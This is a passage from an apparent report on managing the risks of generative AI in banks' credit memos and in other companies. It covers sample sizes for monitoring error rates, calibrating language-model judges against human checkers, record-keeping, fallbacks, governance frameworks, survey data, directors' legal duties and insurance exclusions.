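Testing on the same cases each time makes a change much easier to detect. Suppose the old version makes serious errors on 10 of 500 test files and the new version on 17. If these were two separate random samples, a difference at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the bank couldn't be confident that the new version was worse. But with the same files, the bank can compare the versions file by file, and it finds that the new version corrected one old error and made eight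 new ones. If the versions were equally good, at least eight of the nine changes would be for the worse only about 2% of the time.

The bank first has to find out how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. It can run the old version several times on the same files and count how often a correct answer becomes wrong.

Banks in the Turing report are responding to unexplained vendor updates with lists of versions, written statements from vendors, and assessments of each change. None of these helps when the vendor doesn't know something has gone wrong, as happened to Anthropic in August 2025. The example bank should therefore also run the test every week. If it raises an alarm whenever a result would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, it can expect about one false alarm a year.

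A weekly test can detect some faults in days instead of months, but only if the faults affect the test files. Anthropic's deletion bug in spring 2026 affected sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that ran without breaks would have missed it. The bank should run its test files through the same cloud service and settings as real applications, and add each new type of failure it discovers to the test files. Staff who write the prompts should not see all the files, because they could then improve the test results without improving the memos.

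### How many memos to check

The fixed test can't detect a change in the borrowers' documents, such as a new accounting format that the first model misreads. To find that sort of error, somebody has to compare recent memos with the accounts.

Suppose the share of memos with serious errors rises from 2% to 3%. The bank wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of detecting the change. The number of random checks it needs is approximately:

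n = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)]² ÷ 0.01²

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and 80%, and 0.01 is the difference between the two error rates. The result is about 1,400 checks, which would take the bank seven months at 200 checks a month. By then it would have produced 2,000 × 0.01 × 7 = 140 more memos with serious errors than it expected, and it would still have a one in five chance of missing the change.

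The bank can shorten the wait by checking more of the memos that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose a fifth of the memos are high-risk, perhaps because the accounts are poor scans or the borrower owns several companies. At first, 6% of these memos and 1% of the others have serious errors, or 2% overall. The rates then rise to 10% and 1.25%, or 3% overall. A change from 6% to 10% is much easier to detect than one from 2% to 3%.

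| Monthly checks | Change in the error rate | Checks needed | Time needed | Extra memos with serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **200 random memos** | 2% to 4% overall | 390 | 2 months | 80 |
| **200 random memos** | 2% to 3% overall | 1,400 | 7 months | 140 |
| **150 high-risk memos and 50 others** | 2% to 3% overall, mostly among high-risk memos | 260 high-risk memos | Less than 2 months | 35 |

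Targeted checks can also delay the detection of an increase in errors. If the whole increase came from the ordinary memos, their error rate would rise from 1% to 2.25%, and the bank would need about 530 checks to detect it. At 50 checks a month, that would take nearly eleven months instead of seven. The bank should therefore keep some random checks, and revise the high-risk group when it learns where errors occur.

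The bank also has to weight the results, by multiplying the error rate in each group by that group's share of all memos and adding the two figures. In the first month it would expect to find about nine errors among the 150 high-risk memos and perhaps one among the other 50. Dividing those ten errors by the 200 memos would give an error rate of 5%, more than twice the true rate.

If a proper check takes half an hour, 200 checks a month take 100 hours. To detect the change from 2% to 3% within one month using random checks, the bank would need 700 hours.

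### Using language models as checkers

Many banks will want to use a language model as a checker because it can compare all 2,000 memos with the accounts. The Turing report describes daily monitoring by an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. How closely these grades match human grades depends on the task.

In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), one AI judge agreed with a human researcher on 91.4% of verdicts on finance questions, and another agreed on 90.0%. In *Fin-RATE* (2026), a panel of judges had an agreement score of about 89 to 90 out of 100 on questions about company filings, though the researchers had adjusted the panel to agree with people as closely as possible.

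AI judges and people agree less on open-ended work. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), they picked the same best investment commentary in 52.7% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed an AI judge's scoring of 50 appeal cases. The AI judge's scores for factual consistency correlated at only 0.45 with the experts' scores, the lowest of the four qualities rated. *Evidence-Supported Credit Risk Report Generation Using News-Centric Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) is the study closest to the credit memo. It tested reports on five small and medium-sized firms, and its automatic evaluator was less sensitive to invented content than the financial experts were.

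Agreement can also be a misleading measure when errors are rare. Suppose 40 of 2,000 memos (2%) have serious errors. A checker that approves everything agrees with a perfect expert 98% of the time. A better checker that catches 32 of the wrong memos (80%) and wrongly flags 98 of the good ones (5%) agrees with the expert only 94.7% of the time, but officers who read the 130 flagged memos would find a serious error in about a quarter of them. The bank should therefore measure the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

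In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025), Joseph Breeden suggests giving a checker a list of statements that should be true, rather than asking it whether a message is "ethical". He also suggests sending doubtful cases to people. For the credit memo, the list could include "revenue excludes money from selling equipment" and "the memo mentions every overdue tax bill". The second statement would help find omissions, which a checker can miss if it examines only the claims in the memo.

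The Wells Fargo employees describe another method, in which a model writes the text several times and a checker treats differences between the versions as a sign of invented content. This wouldn't catch the bakery's error if the model counted the van as revenue every time. A checker built on a similar model might also miss the mistake, since models often share errors.

### Calibrating a checker against people

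The Wells Fargo employees wrote that a bank should always have people check a sample to learn how wrong the automated measure could be. These people need to work from the accounts without seeing the checker's result. They should look at memos the checker approved as well as those it flagged, because any errors it missed are among those it approved.

Suppose staff check all 130 flagged memos and find 32 serious errors. They then check 300 of the 1,870 approved memos at random and find none. The error rate among the approved memos could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 19 missed errors. The checker may therefore have missed more than a third of the serious errors.

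Once the bank has good estimates of both rates, it can use the share of flagged memos to estimate the true error rate:

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 2%. But if an update to the checker raised its false-alarm rate to 6%, it would flag about 7.5% of the memos, and the formula, still using 5%, would give an error rate of 3.3%. The bank would look for a problem in the memos when only the checker had changed. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, switching to a different judge raised scores by four to 15 points. The bank should keep the checker's version fixed for as long as possible and recalibrate it after every change.

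AI judges may save less human work than banks hope. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), cited in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), studied the use of human labels to correct a judge's bias. They proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at most halve the number of human labels needed to estimate that model's accuracy. In that case, the 1,400 human checks would fall to 700 at best. A checker much more accurate than the memo writer could save more, and any checker can still help staff decide which memos to read first.

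### What the officer's approval can do

The Wells Fargo employees want experts to review a model's output before anyone uses it in a decision, and don't want the output to feed into an automated workflow. The stored memo bypasses this safeguard because the officer approves it once, and a year later an AI agent may use it in the next review as if every figure were confirmed.

Approval would mean more if the officer had to find a few important figures independently. Before opening the memo, the officer could enter the bakery's revenue, debts and cash from the accounts, and the software could report any differences from the memo's figures. This would take a few minutes, and the officer wouldn't have seen the wrong figure first. It wouldn't check the rest of the memo, including the choice of what to leave out.

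The bank should also measure the officers' performance, for example by planting errors for them to find. At a roundtable in October 2025, senior model risk managers from ten banks and building societies wanted to monitor people as well as models, according to the consultancy Oliver Wyman. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggests voluntary measures including rewarding the quality of reviews and investigating staff who approve everything.

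### Tracing and correcting a wrong figure

When the bank discovers that the bakery's revenue was $400,000, it has to correct the wrong figure in the summary, the memo, the annual review and perhaps a report on all the bank's loans to food businesses. To find these documents, the bank needs a record of where each figure came from and where it was used.

For every important figure, the software could save the source document and page, any calculation, the versions of the model and prompt, and the time. It could also save a link to each document that uses the figure. Staff could then follow the links from the bakery's summary, correct each document, and check whether anyone had made a decision based on it. The FSB recommends keeping records of how data moves through an institution, partly because they help staff find the cause of an error and repair it.

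These records also help after a fault at the vendor. If a vendor admits that its model gave bad answers between 5 August and 4 September, the bank can list the roughly 2,000 memos from that period, rerun them through the repaired system, and ask staff to examine any whose figures change. Without dates and version numbers, the bank might have to recheck every memo since the chain began.

Software can use the same records to catch some errors immediately. The figure $460,000 appears nowhere in the bakery's accounts, so a simple search would have flagged it. A legitimate total might not appear there either, but the software could accept it if the record included a valid calculation. Here the calculation would have added the price of a van to sales, which an officer could easily recognise as wrong.

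The records can't reveal an error that nobody has found, and a model may cite a page that doesn't support its claim. The records also do little good if later reviewers still rely on the memo. The bank should mark copied figures as copies, so that nobody treats two documents with the same source as independent evidence. For the most important figures, reviewers should go back to the accounts.

### Keeping a fallback

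Breeden expects organisations to be reluctant to switch off a faulty AI system that they depend on. He recommends that a bank decide in advance which results would make it disconnect the system, and keep trained staff available to take over. If the fallback is another model, the bank should run and monitor it alongside the main one.

Suppose a person needs three hours to write a credit memo. Writing all 2,000 would take 6,000 hours a month, or about 40 people working 150 hours each. If the bank has kept only ten people who can do this, they can write 500 memos a month, and the bank needs a rule for choosing which applicants to serve first. The staff also need regular practice, which they could get by writing some of each month's memos from scratch. The bank could then compare those memos with the AI's work.

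A bank can't always return to an earlier version of a language model, because vendors withdraw old versions, sometimes with little notice. A second vendor would help during an outage, but its model might make many of the same errors. The FSB also describes partial shutdowns, in which people gradually take over from the system. The example bank could first stop using the chain for large loans, where an error would cost the most, and for poor scans, where errors are most likely. The AI could continue to handle the simpler memos while staff investigate.

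### Three proposals compared

The Turing report, Sharma's framework and the Wells Fargo paper all adapt existing model risk management to generative AI. Sharma, the model risk leader at Citi, sets out six pillars in *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*. He based them on two general American frameworks, one for managing AI risk and one for companies' internal controls.

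| | Turing report | Sharma | Wells Fargo employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the bank controls** | The whole workflow | The AI system and each application built on it | Each use, according to its risk rating |
| **Before use** | Expert review and tests on realistic scenarios | Formal validation and a library of approved prompts | Tests for accuracy, robustness, bias and invented content, plus comparison with simpler methods |
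| **During use** | Continuous monitoring, with more checks after vendor updates | Continuous supervision, prompts that auditors can trace, and human review | Measures with set limits and a planned response to poor results |
| **Support** | Two case studies from financial institutions | A case study of a large bank and a test on 100 excerpts | A detailed method, without test results |

For the credit memo, the Turing report is most useful for deciding what to register, and the Wells Fargo paper is most useful for testing. Only Sharma reports a measured improvement. In his test on excerpts from public documents about financial risk, the rate of invented content fell from 14.2% to 3.1% under his controls. But he used a fixed 2023 version of GPT-4 so that changes to the model wouldn't affect the result. A bank whose vendor keeps updating its model doesn't have that advantage, and today's models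 make different mistakes.

The proposals differ most on how much a bank should rely on testing before use. Sharma wants formal validation for every application, while the Turing report puts more weight on continuous monitoring. The example bank needs both, because validation can keep a chain that misreads one in ten accounts out of use, and monitoring can detect problems that start later. Neither would quickly detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% if the errors were spread evenly across all memos.

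Under all three proposals, the bank still depends on a vendor that can change the model without the bank's knowledge, and it still lacks an outcome that would reveal most errors. People have to supply the correct answers for the tests, and in He and colleagues' study they missed around half of the planted errors. The models, the checker and the officer may also all miss the same error. If the bakery's own accounts had listed the $60,000 as sales, the chain could have copied the figure correctly, and the checker and the officer would have found that it matched, but the memo would still have been wrong.

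## Can companies outside banking use the same controls?

Any company can list its AI tools, test them on cases with known answers and keep a fallback. But most companies have no supervisor who can inspect these controls and require fixes, and many of their decisions are too rare to judge by results. Directors' duties, audits and insurance currently only partly make up for these problems.

Suppose a manufacturer of washing machines uses a language model for two kinds of decision. The model screens 600 possible suppliers a year by reading their accounts, safety certificates and press coverage, and recommends which to approve. About once a year, it also helps draft a proposal for the board to approve an acquisition.

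### What banks have and a manufacturer may lack

| What helps in banks | Supplier screening | Board paper on an acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| **A supervisor who can inspect** | Nobody inspects the screening as a whole, though authorities may enforce particular rules, such as sanctions | Competition authorities may review the deal, but not whether the price makes sense |
| **Independent validators** | Quality engineers or internal auditors could do the work | Few people know enough and have nothing to gain from the deal |
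| **Measurable outcomes** | Late deliveries and faulty parts, but nothing about rejected suppliers | Results come years later and have many causes |
| **Capital at stake** | Losses from bad suppliers, but no capital rule | A possible large loss, but no capital rule |
| **A habit of keeping records** | Approvals and orders, but perhaps not the model's version or prompt | The final paper and the minutes, but perhaps not AI's part in the draft |

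The small number of cases makes supplier screening hard to monitor. If 2% of the reports contain a serious error, the manufacturer gets 12 bad reports a year. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% requires about 1,400 checks, which would take more than two years even if staff checked every report. To address this, the manufacturer can regularly rerun the model on a few hundred old supplier files with known correct answers.

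One board paper a year is too few to give a useful error rate, but staff can check all of it. If the paper makes 60 factual claims and each takes ten minutes to compare with its source, the check takes ten hours, which is little time to spend on a $180 million acquisition. A bank that produces 2,000 credit memos a month would not have enough staff time to check every memo this way.

Checking the facts would not reveal a bad assumption. Suppose the company for sale should produce $10 million in cash next year, and the paper uses a common formula:

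value = next year's cash ÷ (required return − growth rate)

With a required return of 10% and growth of 5% a year, the company is worth $200 million, and $180 million looks cheap. With growth of 3%, it is worth only $143 million. The language model may have copied the 5% correctly from the seller's forecast. To notice the problem, the board needs to see the result under both growth rates and hear from someone willing to argue for the lower one.

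The executives who propose an acquisition usually want it to go ahead, and outside advisers often earn much of their fee only if it does. The board could ask someone in the finance department who has no part in the deal to make the case against it. Independent review is easier to arrange for supplier screening, where a quality engineer who doesn't work for the purchasing manager can check the reports.

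A bank with a poor trading model may have to hold more capital before it suffers a disastrous loss. A manufacturer has no such capital requirement, so a bad model affects its finances only when it causes losses, as happened at Zillow. But the manufacturer also has no incentive to underestimate risk in order to hold less capital.

### Three frameworks

The closest equivalent to the banks' rules is internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep a company's published accounts accurate. American law requires listed companies to assess these checks every year, and the larger ones must also have an outside auditor examine them. Most use a framework from COSO, a body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance managers. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies that framework to generative AI.

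COSO wants a company to list every use of generative AI, search for tools that staff have adopted without permission, and name an owner with the authority to make changes. People should treat the AI's output as a claim that needs evidence, and review it more closely where the risk is higher. The people who set up the AI should not approve its output. A decision memo, such as the manufacturer's board paper, should state its sources and the model's version and known limitations.

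In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team uses AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The tool works well on clean documents but badly on scanned faxes, so the team sends doubtful faxes to a person. A quarterly check later finds that a vendor's update has made the tool less accurate, and the team restores the old version within 24 hours. But a quarterly check can leave a fault unnoticed for up to three months.

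In another case, a marketing team's AI summarises competitors' product launches, but one of its data sources stops updating, so the summaries omit a major competitor's new product. The team responds with automatic checks on how recent its sources are. A board paper on an acquisition could have the same gap even if every claim in it were true.

COSO expects more evidence when managers rely on AI for a control over financial reporting. If AI matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves the entries based only on its output, the company should keep the prompt, the settings, the model's version and the reasons for its choice of sample. If a person repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries, COSO does not count that as reliance. This definition is generous, because a company that repeats 5% of the matches still depends on the AI for the rest.

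The American standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. A company that follows it keeps an inventory of its AI systems, defines who oversees each one, monitors those in use and has a way to switch them off. It also brings in assessors who did not build the system they are assessing. NIST lets the company decide how often to test and how many errors to accept.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how a company manages AI. The company must measure its performance, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. It can leave out some of the standard's more detailed controls if it explains why.

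| | COSO | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Voluntary, but widely used for legally required assessments | Voluntary | Voluntary, though a customer can demand it |
| **Monitoring** | Continuous measurement, plus periodic deeper reviews | Regular measurement in use and plans for failures | Planned measurement, internal audits and management reviews |
| **Human review** | In proportion to risk, with qualified reviewers for important outputs | Defined and documented oversight | The company decides what oversight each use needs |
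| **Outside check** | Auditors examine controls over financial reporting | No official certificate, but a company can hire an assessor | An outside body can certify the company |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that the manufacturer has a process for managing AI, but not that last week's supplier reports were correct. The manufacturer also pays the certifier, which creates a conflict of interest like the one credit rating agencies had when they rated mortgage securities.

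### What companies do in practice

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) used a language model to search the public documents of 2,972 mostly large companies, and people checked at least 10% of the sample. A company can keep an inventory without announcing it, so the results probably understate what companies do. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covered 4,450 businesses, of which 1,870 used AI. ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and related fields, polled people in those fields for its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026).

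| Practice | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| **Publicly reports a formal register of AI models** | 2.7% of companies | Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO |
| **Publicly reports a policy that a person must oversee AI** | 12.4% of companies | Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO |
| **Has a written or informal AI policy** | 17% of businesses that use AI | UK government |
| **People approve most AI actions in advance** | 36% of respondents | ISACA |
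| **Requires staff to disclose AI's part in their work, and enforces this** | 18% of respondents | ISACA |
| **Has a documented and regularly tested way to shut down or override AI** | 12% of respondents | ISACA |

The British summary gives 17% as the share of businesses without a policy, but the detailed results show that 17% had one (5% written and 12% informal). This share is low partly because so many British businesses are sole traders. Among large businesses that used AI, 56% had a written policy.

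The software vendor Optro reports that 34% of organisations have a model inventory, compared with the 2.7% that disclose one. Some of that gap must come from companies that keep an inventory without disclosing it, but a vendor's survey may also attract companies already interested in controls.

Good figures on testing after deployment are scarce. In Australia, Fifth Quadrant's *AI Governance* found that the most common practice was engaging business leaders, which 53% of organisations did, while the safeguards that detect drift were among the least common. The pattern is similar in the international data, where 40% of companies reported oversight by the board or a committee, though a board without a model inventory would struggle to know what it was overseeing.

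In ISACA's survey, another 20% of respondents said their organisation required disclosure but did not enforce it consistently, and 32% said it had no such requirement. Directors at these organisations who receive an acquisition paper may not know which passages a model wrote, or that they should ask to see the sources.

Financial companies are more likely than others to have such controls. About 13% of the financial companies in the sample report a register, compared with 2% of the rest, and they make up 31% of all the companies that report one. In the UK, 20% of finance and insurance businesses that used AI had a written policy, compared with 2% in wholesale and retail. Supervision may be one reason, but financial companies also depend more on data.

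Few companies have publicly adopted the frameworks. In the international sample, 13% of companies said they followed any formal AI framework. Of these, 53% named the European Union's AI Act, which is a law, 12% named NIST's framework, and 10% named an ISO/IEC standard.

### Is a light version worth having?

A manufacturer could adopt a light version of the banks' controls, with an inventory, a named owner for each use, regular sampling and a fallback. Suppose it checks 20 of its 50 supplier reports each month, and one of the 50 has a serious error in a normal month. If a vendor's update made ten reports wrong, the sample would include four of them on average and almost certainly at least one. At half an hour per report, the checks would take ten hours a month. The owner would discover a large fault within weeks and could use the inventory to find other tasks that relied on the same model.

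The same sample would be poor at finding small faults. If staff found no errors in 20 checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 15%, but a manager might take the result as proof that the model works. Fifth Quadrant's *Turning responsible AI into practice* reports that 58% of Australian organisations were confident in their human oversight, but only 23% had fully implemented it. The figures come from a 2025 survey of 418 people responsible for AI, sponsored by the government's National AI Centre (Fifth Quadrant, *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025*).

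The controls can also become mere paperwork. If the purchasing manager owns the screening tool, chooses the sample and reports the results, nobody independent has challenged the tool. A bank's validators can at least appeal to a board that knows examiners may ask questions. The manufacturer would need to give the quality engineer who checks the reports a similar right of appeal and the power to suspend the tool.

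Even quick controls take a lot of staff time if a company applies them to every use of AI. If the manufacturer had 40 uses and spent ten hours a month checking each, it would need nearly three full-time employees. It should therefore sample only the few uses that could cause serious harm, and list the others. A sole trader who uses a chatbot to draft emails probably doesn't need even the list.

### Who could take the supervisor's place?

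Directors have a legal duty to oversee their company, but courts set a low minimum. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors for failing in this duty by bringing a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 case. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two grounds for such a claim: the directors set up no system for reporting risks, or they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, so the claim fails if the directors made an honest but poor attempt at oversight.

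The court applied this test to Boeing in August 2026. Shareholders had sued after a door plug blew out of one of the company's planes in January 2024, alleging that directors and managers had ignored dozens of warning signs. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) explains that the court dismissed the claims because the board had robust reporting systems and had used its business judgement.

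In a case involving the drug company Teligent, a Delaware court let claims proceed against the chief executive and chief scientific officer, who had allegedly failed to tell the board about known problems with the drug regulator. It dismissed the claims against the finance chief, whose core duties did not include compliance with the regulator's rules (Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). Naming an owner for each AI system might therefore make it clearer who must report a serious fault.

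No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Under the existing test, the manufacturer's directors would probably be safe if they received regular reports on AI and responded to them in good faith, even if the sampling behind the reports was too small to find most errors. The law firm Akin warned in *Does AI Care About Caremark?* that AI makes mistakes that people without expertise in the subject cannot identify. Directors therefore have a practical reason to ask how staff checked an acquisition paper, whatever a court might later decide.

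External auditors are more like supervisors because they are independent and can demand records. The accounting firm EisnerAmper expects them to use COSO's guidance more often when they examine controls that involve AI. But their legal task is to audit the accounts. They might test a tool that matches suppliers' invoices to orders, but would have little reason to ask whether the manufacturer had rejected good suppliers. They would examine how the manufacturer recorded an acquisition, but only after the board had approved the deal.

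A company can pay for a wider audit. The accounting firm Grant Thornton surveyed nearly 1,000 American business leaders, and 78% were not fully confident that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days (Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*). Grant Thornton sells audit and advisory services, so it benefits if companies worry about their AI governance.

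Insurers could demand controls as a condition of cover, but many are choosing to exclude AI instead. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability insurance in January 2026. By July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use three such exclusions. The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Carrier Management (2026).

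Suppose the manufacturer's AI approves a supplier with a forged safety certificate, and a faulty part from that supplier starts a fire in a customer's home. If the exclusion applies, the manufacturer must pay for the damage instead of its insurer. The manufacturer then has a stronger reason to check certificates, but the insurer no longer has a reason to inspect the manufacturer's controls.

Some insurance exclusions could discourage companies from keeping good records. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes one that applies to any claim "in any way involving" the customer's use of generative AI. Under that wording, a log that helps the manufacturer trace a bad supplier report could also help its insurer refuse the claim.
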